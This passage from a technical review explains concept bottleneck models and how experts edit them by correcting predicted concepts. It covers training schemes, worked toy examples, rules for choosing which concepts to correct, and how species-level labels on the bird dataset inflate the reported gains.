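# Concept interventions on concept bottleneck models as a test of model editing

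## Concept bottleneck models and two ways to edit them

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that first estimates a fixed list of concepts, which are properties that people have named in advance, such as "bone spur" in a knee X-ray or "black wing" in a photograph of a bird. It then computes its answer from those estimates alone. An ordinary network, called a dense network here, goes straight from input to answer. Its internal values are not labeled, so a person who spots a mistake has nothing obvious to correct. In a bottleneck model, a radiologist who disagrees about a bone spur can change that estimate and see whether the diagnosis changes.

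Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave the design its present name and tested it on images of knees and birds. They cite systems from 2009 for recognising faces and identifying animals that also predicted concepts first, but end-to-end neural networks soon became more accurate. They contributed a simple method for turning a modern network into a bottleneck model and studied what happens when someone overwrites the predicted concepts. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *What's in the Bottle?*, reviewed more than 100 papers on these models and found that over 80% used only images, so most of what is known about editing through concepts concerns image classifiers.

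### From X-ray to concepts to grade

In the knee example, the input x is an X-ray and the answer y is a grade for the severity of osteoarthritis. The model uses ten concepts that radiologists use when they assign the grade. These concepts describe bone spurs, hardening of the bone and narrowing of the joint space, each at particular places in the knee. The concept encoder g turns the X-ray into ten numbers, one for each concept, and the label predictor f turns those numbers into a grade. The whole model is ŷ = f(g(x)), so the image can influence the grade only through the ten numbers.

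To build a concept bottleneck model, Koh and colleagues took an existing image network, resized one layer to have one unit per concept, and added a training penalty that pushes each unit to match its concept's label. For the knees, f was a small three-layer network. For the birds, it was a single linear layer, which is a table with one weight for each pair of concept and species. The training images need concept labels, but the trained model needs only an image.

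Three image datasets recur in the experiments. CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds) contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Koh and colleagues used 112 yes-or-no attributes for it and gave every bird of a species the same attribute labels by majority vote. From OAI (the Osteoarthritis Initiative), they used 36,369 observations of single knees from 4,172 patients, with grades on a four-level scale. MetaShift (Liang and Zou, 2022) contains 12,868 sets of natural images from 410 classes. Experimenters can use these sets to build training and test data that differ in context, such as photographs of tables with a dog beside them and tables without.

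Two measures describe how well such a model works. Task accuracy is how often f(g(x)) gives the right answer, and concept accuracy is how often g(x) gives the right concepts, averaged over all of them. For the knees, where the answer and the concepts are graded quantities, Koh and colleagues report the size of the error instead. High accuracy on one measure does not guarantee high accuracy on the other. Their bird models got only about 3% of attributes wrong, or three or four per photograph, yet named the wrong species 20% to 24% of the time. Koh and colleagues also note in a footnote that if the validation images share the biases of the training images, a model that detects a concept from an accidental cue can still have high concept accuracy.

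The concepts that g passes to f can be hard, meaning 0 or 1, or soft, meaning continuous scores. Soft scores are either probabilities or logits, the unbounded numbers that a sigmoid function maps to probabilities. Scores of 0.83 and 0.97 both mean "bone spur present" to a human reader, but the label predictor can respond to them differently. This allows concept leakage, in which a score carries information beyond the concept itself. Soft scores are nonetheless the usual choice in the literature that Knab and colleagues surveyed.

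The design also assumes that once the concepts are known, the image adds almost no information about the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, writes this as I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0. An incomplete concept set breaks this condition, and Espinosa Zarlenga considers incompleteness typical in real datasets because labels are expensive and nobody can list every relevant property beforehand. A model with an incomplete set must either lose accuracy or get the missing information to the answer some other way.

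### Three ways to train the two halves

Each training example has an input x, its true concepts c and its true answer y. The task loss T penalizes a wrong answer, and the concept loss K penalizes wrong concepts, summed over all concepts. Σ denotes a sum over the training examples. Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes.

| Scheme | Loss for the concept encoder g | Loss for the label predictor f |
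|---|---|---|
| Independent | Σ K(g(x), c) | Σ T(f(c), y) |
| Sequential | Σ K(g(x), c) | Σ T(f(g(x)), y), with g already fixed |
| Joint | Σ [T(f(g(x)), y) + λ K(g(x), c)] | the same loss, minimised together with g |

In the independent scheme, the label predictor f is trained on the true concepts and receives the encoder's predictions only when the model is in use. These predictions follow a different distribution from the true concepts, so the model will probably lose some accuracy if nobody corrects them. But the values an expert enters are the same kind that f was trained on.

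In the sequential scheme, f instead learns from the encoder's own output, including its mistakes, and can adapt to them, for example by giving little weight to a concept that g predicts badly. True concept values then differ from the inputs f was trained on.

In joint training, the task loss also acts on the encoder, so the concept scores can drift from the human labels where that improves the answer. A larger weight λ on the concept loss limits this drift more strongly. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes a dense network with a narrow layer, and as λ grows very large, it behaves like a sequential model. Koh and colleagues chose the value that gave the best task accuracy while keeping concept accuracy high, which was 1 for the knees and 0.01 for the birds.

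Before any correction, the joint model misclassified 19.9% of test photographs of birds, the independent model 24.0% and the sequential model 24.3%, compared with 17.5% for a dense network of the same shape. On the knee task, all three bottleneck models had a typical error of 0.42 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 3, level with the dense network or slightly better. Which training scheme looks best depends on whether anyone intends to intervene. Knab and colleagues found no dominant scheme in the later literature either. They regard independent training as usually preferable for interventions, but it may need concept labels for training both halves.

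### Editing one answer or the whole model

A person can edit such a model in two ways. A local edit, known in the literature as a concept intervention, changes the answer to one input. The expert replaces a predicted concept with her own value and f recomputes the answer, while the model itself stays the same. A global edit changes the model, usually the label predictor, and so alters its behaviour on every input.

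When f is linear, the score for a class is w₁ĉ₁ + w₂ĉ₂ + … + b, where ĉ₁, ĉ₂, … are the predicted concepts, w₁, w₂, … are that class's weights and b is a constant. Correcting concept 1 from ĉ₁ to its true value c₁ changes the score by w₁(c₁ − ĉ₁) for that input only. Setting w₁ to zero, or pruning the concept, removes w₁ĉ₁ from the score for every input, including those nobody has examined.

These edits repair different faults. Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks*, distinguish errors of the encoder from errors of the label predictor. If the encoder mistakes an imaging artefact for a bone spur, the natural remedy is to overwrite the concept's value. But suppose every table in the training photographs had a dog next to it, and the model learned to count "dog" as evidence for "table". In a new picture of a dog and no table, the encoder may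 well detect the dog correctly, and the user could then correct the answer only by entering something false about the picture. The fault is in the weight that joins "dog" to "table", so the user has to edit that weight.

Most published interventions are local. According to Steinmann and colleagues, people typically applied them once and then discarded them, so a user has to correct the same mistake each time it recurs. The follow-up work that Knab and colleagues describe is mostly about getting more from each correction within a single input, by choosing which concepts to ask about and in what order, and by using one corrected value to update related ones. Steinmann and colleagues instead propose keeping a memory of corrected mistakes and reapplying a stored correction when a new input is close enough to an old one in the encoder's internal representation.

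Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, explicitly distinguished local from global edits. They noted that earlier work had shown how to fix the prediction for a single input but not how to improve the whole model, and they pruned concepts from bottlenecks fitted to already trained networks. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, argue more sharply that test-time corrections address surface errors and that the same flaws in reasoning inevitably return on new samples. Their global edit deletes the unwanted concepts and then retrains both halves of the model. They think deletion alone is too weak because the remaining concepts may still carry part of the deleted signal and the model may have neglected concepts it should have used.

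### What a convincing test would show

An edit is convincing if it fixes the error it was meant to fix, keeps correct answers correct, carries over to new inputs with the same fault, and improves performance more than the same information would in a dense network. Showing only that the answer changes when someone changes a concept is a weak result, because the architecture almost guarantees it.

The first three conditions come from research on editing ordinary networks, where they are called reliability, locality and generality. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021) gave early definitions. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024) restated them for image classifiers in *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers*, and Zhu, Wu and Shen (2026) turned them into scores for models that answer questions about medical images in *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models*.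 Reliability, the simplest, requires only that the edited model give the right answer on the input that prompted the edit.

The 2021 paper measured locality by how far the model's output probabilities shift on unrelated inputs. Yang and colleagues require that behaviour on those inputs not change at all, while Zhu and colleagues count only the correct answers that an edit breaks. This last definition suits concept bottlenecks best, because changing one wrong answer to another does little harm. A local edit affects only its own input, so it passes trivially on all others. But a user who corrects a concept in an image the model had already classified correctly may make the answer wrong. Steinmann and colleagues call an intervention valid when this does not happen. Average accuracy does not show how often it happens, because a rise from 70% to 80% could come from ten repairs and no new errors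 per hundred images, or from eighteen repairs and eight new errors.

Testing an edit's generality requires deciding which inputs count as related. Yang and colleagues treat two images as neighbours if they are similar in meaning, such as images from the same category, while Zhu and colleagues test an edit on the same finding in other patients and under other imaging protocols. A plain local edit has no generality by construction. Global edits affect every input, but locality is harder for them because a weight that misleads the model on one group of images may be useful on another. Zhu and colleagues found the same tension outside bottleneck models. Editors that changed the network's weights by gradient methods transferred well but did serious damage elsewhere, while those that kept edits in a separate memory showed roughly the opposite pattern.

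The fourth condition is the easiest to forget. A bottleneck model needs concept labels for the training images and, at test time, an expert's reading of the new image, while a dense network needs neither. To measure how much the training labels help on their own, Koh and colleagues trained a dense network to predict the concepts as a side task. On the birds its error was 16.2%, better than both the plain dense network and the best bottleneck, and on the knees it roughly tied with the bottlenecks. So the concept labels were useful even without a bottleneck. However, such a network does not support concept edits, because its answer does not depend on its concept outputs.

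The expert's contribution at test time is harder to measure. A radiologist who reads ten features off an X-ray has supplied most of the information that determines the grade, and could have graded the knee herself with little more effort. Koh and colleagues see a stronger case for intervention when concepts are easier to identify than answers, as when someone can see the colour of a bird's wing but doesn't know its exact species. Global edits raise a similar question. The obvious alternative is to fine-tune the network, continuing its training on labelled examples from the new conditions. Someone who knows only that dogs are irrelevant to recognising tables gives the model far less information than a set of newly labelled photographs would, and a fair comparison has to account for that difference.

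## Correcting concepts at test time: the procedure and the first results

To intervene on one input, a user first runs the model, and the concept encoder g scores every concept. She then replaces the scores of the concepts she wants to check with her own values, and the label predictor f recomputes the answer from the corrected and uncorrected scores. The encoder does not run again, so if f is linear, the recomputation takes a few multiplications.

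*Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues, 2025) uses "policy" for the rule that picks which concepts to correct and "strategy" for the rule that sets their new values. Either can fail on its own. For example, a radiologist may check exactly the finding that misled the model but enter a value that f handles badly.

### A worked example

Take a toy knee model with two concepts, bone spur and joint-space narrowing. Its label predictor has a weight of 2 for the spur, a weight of 3 for the narrowing and a bias of −2, and the answer is "severe" whenever the total is above zero. For one X-ray the encoder gives the spur a score of 0.9 and the narrowing a score of 0.2:

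2 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.2 − 2 = 0.4, so the answer is "severe".

The radiologist looks at the image and decides that the supposed spur is an artefact. She sets its score to 0:

2 × 0 + 3 × 0.2 − 2 = −1.4, so the answer is "not severe".

The total fell by 1.8, which is the concept's weight (2) times the change in its score (0.9). She did not check the narrowing, so it kept its score of 0.2 and the intervention was partial.

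Suppose she also checks the narrowing and finds that it is present. Setting it to 1 gives 3 − 2 = 1, and the answer is "severe" again. The model's first answer was right because the encoder's two mistakes had cancelled out. Correcting only one of them made the answer wrong. A partial intervention always carries this risk, even if every value the expert supplies is true and f is a perfect rule for the grade.

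The intervention changes a concept score inside the model, not the knee itself. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may accompany arthritis without causing it. Inducing swelling in a healthy knee would not give the patient arthritis, but entering the true state of the swelling can still improve the model's grade. A correction can therefore be useful when the concept predicts the answer, even if it doesn't cause it. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), which proposes synthetic benchmarks for these models, lists a second kind of intervention, in which the user edits the raw input so that the concept appears or disappears. The edited input passes through the encoder, which overwriting a score bypasses.

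### Choosing a value when the label predictor reads logits

In the toy model, f takes scores between 0 and 1, so an absent concept is entered as 0. In the sequential and joint bird models of Koh and colleagues, f takes logits instead. The logit of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which turns 0.9 into about 2.2 and 0.2 into about −1.4. Entering 0 for an absent concept would therefore mean a probability of 0.5, and entering 1 for a present concept would mean a probability of only about 0.73. A probability of exactly 1 corresponds to an infinite logit, which f cannot use, so the experimenter has to choose a finite value instead.

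For each concept, Koh and colleagues took the logits that the encoder produced over the training data and used the 5th percentile to mean "absent" and the 95th to mean "present". Both are values that f could plausibly receive from the encoder, but the choice of percentile is arbitrary, as they admit. It can also fail for rare concepts. If only 3% of training images show a concept, the 95th percentile comes from an image that does not show it, and the substitute for "present" may be a logit for "probably absent". The rarest bird attributes are close to the 5% limit, since Koh and colleagues kept every attribute that at least 10 of the 200 species (5%) have.

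Hoffmann and colleagues choose a small number ε and use the logits of ε and 1 − ε, which are about −4.6 and 4.6 when ε = 0.01. This treats rare and common concepts alike, but the encoder may never produce logits that extreme, so f may receive inputs outside the range it was trained on.

### The first experiments, on knees and birds

The table below compares the models in Koh and colleagues' experiments before anyone corrects a concept. The knee columns give the root-mean-square error (RMSE) on a grade that runs from 0 to 3. Koh and colleagues rescaled the knee concepts to a common spread, so a concept error of 0.53 is about half a standard deviation.

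| Model | Knee grade, RMSE | Bird species, error | Knee concepts, RMSE | Bird concepts, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| Dense network with the same narrow layer | 0.441 | 17.5% | – | – |
| Dense network without the narrow layer | 0.443 | 17.3% | – | – |
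| Dense network with concepts as a side task | 0.425 | 16.2% | – | – |

The differences on the knee data are small, and the independent model's result varied by about 0.024 between random starts, which is more than its gap to the others. On the bird data, the two dense networks show that the narrow layer alone barely lowers accuracy, but accuracy falls when training also forces that layer to match human concepts.

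Koh and colleagues offer a small piece of theory about when a bottleneck should help. They consider a linear problem with d input dimensions and k concepts, in which the concepts have noise variance σ_C² and the answer has noise variance σ_Y². A model's excess error is the part of its squared error that even the best possible predictor would avoid. As the training set grows, the excess error of an independent bottleneck, divided by that of an ordinary regression, is at most

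(k/d · σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²).

With 10 concepts, 1,000 input dimensions and an answer four times as noisy as the concepts, the bound is (0.01 × 4 + 1) / 5, or about 0.21. So a few cleanly measured concepts can replace a lot of training data. The knee results fit this, as a sequential model trained on about a quarter of the data matched the dense network trained on all of it. But on the bird data, the dense network and the joint model were more accurate than the other two at every training set size.

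In the interventions, Koh and colleagues replaced the human expert with an oracle, a program that looks up the dataset's label for any concept. For the knee dataset, they fixed the order of correction in advance. They corrected each of the ten concepts on its own in the validation images and ranked the concepts by how much each correction improved the predicted grade. They then followed this order for every test patient, correcting the top concept, then the top two, and so on.

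Correcting two of the ten concepts cut the RMSE from more than 0.4 to about 0.3, which removes roughly half of the squared error. That is a large effect for two questions per X-ray. No dense network in the table has an RMSE near 0.3, though none of them received any help at test time.

Koh and colleagues suggest that a radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, though they say that showing this would take careful studies with human readers. They base this on how the knees were labeled. Two radiologists graded each knee, and a third settled certain disagreements, while a single radiologist read eight of the ten concepts. Correcting the model with one person's concept readings therefore brought its predictions closer to a grade that more than one radiologist had determined.

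The bird experiment needed a more complicated procedure. The 112 attributes include groups that describe a single property, such as a red wing, a black wing and a brown wing, and nobody would ask an expert about each separately. Koh and colleagues grouped attributes whose names begin the same way and had the oracle supply the values for a whole group in one query. They queried the groups in random order because they had retrained the final models on the validation set and could no longer use it to rank the groups. Parts of the bird are hidden in some photographs. The main text describes replacing a concept only when it is visible, but the appendix describes setting every attribute of a hidden part to "absent", whatever the species. Under the appendix's rule, the oracle supplies some false values, for example that a crow does not have black wings when its wings are out of view.

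Correction also improved accuracy substantially on the birds, but only after several groups had been corrected. Koh and colleagues attribute the slow start to the random order, since many of the queries were probably irrelevant to the bird. They also call the results optimistic, because the oracle never makes mistakes and assigns the same attributes to all birds of a species.

### When corrections help less, or do harm

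The independent model gained most from intervention on both tasks. On the knee task, it started slightly behind the sequential and joint models but ended ahead of them once the oracle had replaced all ten concepts. It gained more because its label predictor learned from true concept values, while the other two models' predictors learned from the encoder's output.

On the bird data, correction did not improve the joint model, which had the best accuracy of the three before correction. Koh and colleagues suspected that the percentile substitutes were the cause, so they trained another joint model whose label predictor takes probabilities as input, which let the oracle enter 0 and 1 directly. Corrections worked better on this model, but its error before any correction was 22.4%, up from 19.9%. They think the sigmoid function that produces the probabilities made training harder.

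Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, again found independent training the best scheme for intervention in general. On SkinCon, a set of skin images with clinical concepts, correcting the concepts of the sequential and joint models raised the average error, whichever rule they used to choose which concepts to correct. They suspect that the dataset's limited list of concepts partly explains this. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also reports that, under Koh and colleagues' protocol, the error of standard models sometimes rose as more concepts were corrected.

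The effect of correction also depends on how strongly training ties the scores to the concepts. As a control, Koh and colleagues trained a joint knee model with the concept loss weight λ set to 0.01 instead of 1. Replacing its concept scores with the true values slightly increased the test error, because the scores no longer lined up well with the human concepts. The joint bird model, which failed to gain from correction, also had λ = 0.01. However, the two tasks have losses on different scales, so the same λ may not give the same balance.

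Koh and colleagues were surprised to find that corrections helped less when they replaced the three-layer label predictor of the knee models with a single linear layer. The task and concept errors before intervention had stayed about the same. They write that the cause is unclear and leave it for future work.

The model with a linear label predictor f gained less from correcting concepts on individual cases. Part of the explanation may be that a linear f cannot follow the real grading rule exactly if that rule depends on combinations of findings. Once every concept in an independent model is corrected, the encoder no longer affects the grade, and the remaining error measures how well f turns true concepts into a grade. Before correction, the encoder's larger mistakes could hide f's shortfall. This result comes from one dataset, but it matters for model editing because a person can read and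 prune a linear predictor's weights, which makes it the easiest version to edit globally.

Koh and colleagues conclude that task accuracy and concept accuracy are not enough to tell how well interventions will work on a model, because two models can score alike on both and respond very differently to the same corrections. They add that the average over all concepts may also hide poor accuracy on a few that matter. They had argued at the outset that high concept accuracy suggests the predicted concepts match the real ones, and that interventions on a model with low concept accuracy should not be expected to mean much. Their experiments do not overturn this, so high concept accuracy remains a minimum requirement.

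A more recent comparison on the bird dataset shows the same gap between accuracy and response to correction. Hoffmann and colleagues worked with stochastic concept bottleneck models, which treat the concept logits as correlated random quantities with a covariance matrix Σ. Correcting one concept then shifts the others. If a user moves the logit of concept 1 from its predicted mean μ₁ to a new value η₁, the expected logit of concept 2 moves from μ₂ to

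μ₂ + (Σ₂₁ / Σ₁₁)(η₁ − μ₁).

If the covariance Σ₂₁ is 0.6 and the variance Σ₁₁ is 1, raising the first logit by 3 raises the second by 1.8 without asking the expert another question.

Before any correction, a stochastic model trained from scratch was less accurate than the ordinary bottleneck, with 65.5% against 67.4% of species right and 94.5% against 94.9% of concepts right. Hoffmann and colleagues then corrected the concepts one after another, starting with the most uncertain, and measured the area under the resulting accuracy curve, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The stochastic model scored 0.967 and the ordinary one 0.955. Choosing a model by either initial accuracy figure would therefore have favoured the one that responded less well to correction. Adding the covariance module to an already trained bottleneck gave 68.4% of species right and an area of 0.968, in about a tenth of the time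 needed to train a new model. Hoffmann and colleagues tested only this dataset.

### Whether the meaning of the concept matters

In all of these experiments the oracle supplies true labels, and accuracy usually rises. The rise alone does not show that the meaning of the concepts matters, because increasing some of the model's internal values might help for reasons unrelated to a concept such as black wings. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) includes a control for this.

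Their model is an unusual bottleneck built on CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, whose weights stay fixed. One concept layer turns an image into a list of concept values, and a second turns a class name such as "black-footed albatross" into a list for the same concepts. To score a class, the model multiplies the two lists concept by concept, adds the five largest products, and divides the sum by the lengths of the two lists as vectors. The class's list replaces the weights of an ordinary label predictor. For the bird images, a language model wrote the 370 concepts, and an automatic object detector labeled the images with them.

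The edit also differs from Koh and colleagues' procedure, which overwrites the concept values. Shi and colleagues instead added a fixed amount to every concept that the labels mark as present and left the rest unchanged. The amount was a multiple of δ, the 90th percentile of the model's positive concept values (about 2.24 for the birds). They also tried replacing all the values with the labels, as 0s and 1s, and zeroing every concept that lacked a positive label. The results on the bird test set were as follows.

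| Edit to the concept values | Accuracy | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.46% | – | – |
| Add 0.5δ to concepts labeled present | 83.16% | 60.67% | 9.92% |
| Add 1δ | 77.22% | 61.12% | 17.82% |
| Add 2δ | 71.74% | 59.43% | 24.46% |
| Replace all values with 0 or 1 | 58.64% | 54.44% | 40.07% |
| Zero all concepts not labeled present | 52.50% | 12.03% | 35.04% |
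| Add 0.5δ, with the concept labels shuffled | 53.54% | not reported | not reported |

The best edit raised accuracy by 6.7 points. It repaired roughly 830 of the 5,790 test images and broke about 440 that the model had classified correctly. Larger additions repaired no more images and broke many more. On ImageNet, a set of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes, the same edit caused far fewer new errors per repair. Accuracy rose from 81.74% to 87.06%, with 41.08% of the errors fixed and 2.67% of the right answers broken. Shi and colleagues picked the best of three strengths using the same test images on which they report the gain, so these figures are probably a little flattering.

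Full replacement, the procedure that worked best for Koh and colleagues' independent knee model, cut accuracy by 18 points here. Shi and colleagues blame the loss of the graded values, the shift away from the training data, and the labels, which treat every undetected concept as absent. Human judges checked 453 pairs of images and concepts and found that about 91% of the detector's positive labels were right. But among concepts that the model scored highly and the detector had never looked for in the image, the judges found 73% to be present. Full replacement sets the values for those present concepts to 0, which makes them wrong.

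As a control, Shi and colleagues randomly permuted the concept labels, so that a label for "black wing" might raise the value for "hooked beak". The shuffling preserved the number of positive labels per image and the overall frequency of labels, and they repeated it with five random seeds. Accuracy on the birds fell to 53.54%, nearly 23 points below the unedited model and 29.6 points (95% confidence interval 28.5 to 30.8) below the correctly aligned edit. On ImageNet, the shuffled edit gave 81.08%, slightly below the unedited 81.74%. The gain therefore depends on raising the right concepts.

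The control has a limitation that comes from how the labels were made. For each training image, the detector searched only for concepts that the language model had listed for that image's true class. A positive label on an albatross photograph is therefore always for a concept on the albatross list. If the test labels were made the same way, they contain information about the correct species as well as about the picture. Shuffling removes both kinds of information, so the control cannot separate their effects.

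Another of Shi and colleagues' experiments suggests that the class information is considerable. On ImageNet they deleted all concept values outside the list the detector had searched for, without correcting anything, and accuracy rose from 81.91% to 86.46%. They present this as a diagnostic that depends on the annotations, not as a usable method, but the gain of 4.5 points is close to the 5.3 points from the intervention. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) reports a more extreme case in a different model whose labels are also specific to each class. When its researchers replaced every concept name with random, meaningless text, the model could still classify some images correctly from only one or two of these "concepts". A better control for the bird experiment would give each photograph the concept labels of another photograph of the same species. If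 the gain remained, it would come from knowing the species.

Researchers can also supply deliberately wrong concept values, which should lower accuracy if the answer depends on the concept layer. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) found that models that kept the evidence for each concept more cleanly in its own group of internal filters gained more from correct values and lost more from incorrect ones. This is good evidence against a hidden route around the concepts. It does not rule out class information in the labels, because labels that give away the species would also help when correct and mislead when wrong.

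Some recent intervention results lack such a check. Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Caption Bottleneck Models*, replace the concept list with written descriptions of the image, which a separate text classifier reads. They took the 20 most often misclassified classes in each of three datasets and added to each description the phrase that ranks highest for the image's true class. Accuracy rose from 41.7% to 55.5% on the birds, and by 12 to 13 points on flowers and on small everyday images. But they chose the phrase using the correct answer, and nobody verified that it fits the photograph. The paper reports no run with a random phrase or one from a wrong class, so the gain could reflect little more than a hint about the label.

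## Which concepts are corrected, and by whom

In the knee and bird experiments, the experimenter had to decide which concepts to correct first, what counted as a concept's true value, and who supplied it. Each decision considerably changes the measured gain.

### The order of correction

Koh and colleagues corrected the knee concepts in one fixed order for all patients and the bird concepts in random order. Neither order depends on the image, although the encoder's confidence about a bone spur may vary from one X-ray to the next. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* tested rules that score every concept on every input and send the highest-scoring one to the expert first.

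The toy knee model shows how the rules differ. It has a weight of 2 for the spur, a weight of 3 for the narrowing and a bias of −2. Its encoder scored the spur, which was absent, at 0.9 and the narrowing, which was present, at 0.2. The two mistakes offset each other, so the answer was still right. In the table, k is the number of concepts.

| Rule | What it ranks concepts by | Runs of the label predictor | Checks first in the toy model |
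|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Chance | 1 | Either |
| Uncertainty | How close the score is to 0.5 | 1 | Narrowing |
| Contribution | The score times its effect on the class scores | 3 | Spur |
| Expected change | How far the predicted probabilities would move, on average, if an expert set the concept to 0 or 1 | 2k + 2 | Narrowing |
| Expected uncertainty decrease | How much more certain the answer would become, on the same average | 2k + 2 | Narrowing |
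| Largest error | The distance between the score and the true label | 1 | Spur |

The two "expected" rules weight the possible outcomes by the encoder's score. For the narrowing, "absent" gets 80% of the weight and "present" gets 20%. If a sigmoid turns the total into a probability, the expected change is about 0.10 for the narrowing and 0.04 for the spur.

Checking the narrowing first raises the total from 0.4 to 2.8 and keeps the answer right, while checking the spur first makes it wrong. Even the largest-error rule makes the wrong choice in this invented case. That rule did exceptionally well on every dataset in the experiments, but nobody can use it in practice because it needs the true labels before the expert has given them.

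On the bird dataset, halving the error took 43 concept corrections in random order and 12 with the uncertainty rule. After 20 corrections, random order had lowered the error by less than 4 points and the uncertainty rule by more than 16. The uncertainty rule also adds almost no computation, because it uses scores the encoder has already produced. On SkinCon, the set of skin images, the expected-change rule did best, by a smaller margin.

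The advantage over random order shrinks when one question covers a group of related attributes. The bird attributes form 28 groups, and random order needed 11 of them to halve the error, while the uncertainty rule needed 7. The difference is a factor of about 1.6, compared with 3.6 for single attributes. The smaller factor is probably closer to real use, because an expert who looks at the wing settles all the wing colours at once. The contribution rule no longer beat random order, and Shin and colleagues suspect that averaging the scores within a group loses information.

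The study also compared two ways of dividing the expert's corrections among images. One gives every image the same number, and the other sets a total for a batch, so that hard images can receive more. Setting a total for the batch worked better for nearly every rule for choosing concepts.

The expected-change rule needs 226 runs of the label predictor for 112 concepts. With a linear predictor, these runs take far less time than a quick look by an expert. Choosing concepts in random order does as well only if the expert answers quickly compared with the time needed to run the model, a case Shin and colleagues regard as hypothetical.

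No usable rule was best in every setting. The expected-uncertainty rule did worse than random order when the researchers trained the two halves of the model sequentially or jointly. In synthetic data, it also did worse than random order when no classes had similar concepts, but it was the best usable rule when classes came in groups of ten with similar concepts. Halving the error took two corrections with moderately noisy inputs and 17 with extremely noisy ones. When the researchers hid half of the relevant concepts from the model, about 13% of the answers stayed wrong after correction, compared with none when they hid nothing.

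### Ranking concepts with small trees

All of these rules score concepts one at a time, but some answers depend on combinations. *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shen, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) looks for the combinations that matter to a given input.

Shen and colleagues first turn every predicted concept into a 0 or a 1. They then use FIGS (Fast Interpretable Greedy Sum-Trees) to train a second model that imitates the label predictor. Each tree in this model is a short series of yes-or-no questions about concepts, and the score for each class is the sum of the trees' contributions. An input follows one path down each tree. Each path, which they call an interaction, involves at most three concepts.

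The paths are then ranked by the variance of their contributions to the class scores. Suppose there are three species. A path that adds 1 to the score of each does not change which species is predicted, and its variance is zero. A path that adds 3 to the score of one species and nothing to the others has a variance of 2, so the expert checks its concepts first.

The trees that imitate the original linear predictor were somewhat less accurate than it on images. On the bird dataset, the trees identified species with 75.9% accuracy, against 79.8% for the linear predictor. On TravelingBirds, a version of the dataset in which each species' background changes between training and testing, the trees reached 47.9% and the linear predictor 51.8%. With corrections, the tree model overtook the linear one after three interactions on the bird dataset and after one on TravelingBirds, where it needed 7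 interactions to reach the accuracy that the linear model reached after 30.

The choice of concepts explains only part of that gap. The tree model takes corrections as 0 or 1, while the linear model takes percentile values instead, and Shen and colleagues credit the binary values with some of the improvement. In a separate test that kept the linear predictor and changed only the ranking, the trees still chose better concepts than a random ranking or one based on the linear weights. Shen and colleagues did not compare the trees with the uncertainty rule, which is much simpler and performed well in the 2023 experiments.

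Shen and colleagues also tested two text tasks, sorting news by topic and predicting the ratings of restaurant reviews. Three doctoral students labeled the concepts in a small set of texts that the model had misjudged. The tree ranking needed fewer corrections to fix an answer and left fewer texts that could not be fixed, whereas the ranking from linear weights did worse than chance. One diner praised everything except the loud music and gave four stars, but the model predicted five. It had relied heavily on the concept "customer expectations", which the review does not mention. Only the tree ranking brought that concept to the annotator's attention, and a single correction fixed the rating. Since the students annotated only wrong answers, this test could not detect corrections that turn right answers wrong.

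### Concept labels shared by a whole species

The bird models use 112 yes-or-no concepts to tell 200 species apart, though eight well-chosen ones would be enough, since 2⁸ is 256. Whether a bird's true concept values identify its species depends on how the dataset assigns those values.

The original labels describe individual photographs and are noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs carry the label "black wings", every crow photograph gets that label. All photographs of a species therefore share the same 112 concept values. If no two species have the same values, the true concepts together identify the species, and the label predictor only has to learn a lookup table. Shin and colleagues' results fit this. Correcting every concept reduced the error to 0% on the bird dataset but left it at around 29% on SkinCon.

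The vote inflates the measured gain because the oracle can supply concept values that are not visible in the photograph. If a crow is photographed from behind, the label for its breast colour comes from other photographs of crows. An expert could supply that label only if she already knew the bird was a crow, and then she would not need the model. This is one reason Koh and colleagues called their bird results optimistic. The knee results do not have this problem, because two patients with the same grade can have different concept values.

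Some of the uncertainty rule's advantage may come from the same source. The encoder's predictions are likely to be uncertain for parts of the bird that are hidden in the image, so the rule will often select concepts about those parts. For these concepts, the species-level label adds information that is missing from the image.

Entering "absent" for every hidden part, as the appendix of Koh and colleagues describes, does not solve the problem. Shin and colleagues tested this on bird images for which the encoder had predicted every concept correctly, so corrections should have changed nothing. Instead, the error rose with each correction, to more than seven times its starting value. The label predictor had learned to associate black terns with black wings, for example, so marking a tern's black wings "absent" because they are out of view can raise the error.

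The majority vote also mislabels unusual individuals. Most black terns in the dataset have black underparts, but some have white ones. Shin and colleagues found that the model tended to classify these birds correctly only if it got the colour of their underparts wrong. An expert who corrected the colour to white could therefore make a correct classification wrong. Shin and colleagues warn that the same would happen with concepts such as race or gender if a dataset's majority decided everyone's label.

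*Measuring What Matters* tests correction without the vote in a small experiment on the first 25 bird species, about 1,400 photographs, using each photograph's original labels for all 312 attributes. The model named 39.6% of the birds correctly. Correcting up to ten concepts raised this to 42.5%, and correcting all of them raised it to 70.6%. Full correction therefore left 29% of the answers wrong, even with only an eighth of the species. The experiment was a single run with noisy labels and little training data, so this error rate is not a fair replacement for the 0% figure, though the two are far apart.

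### Perfect, expert and language-model correctors

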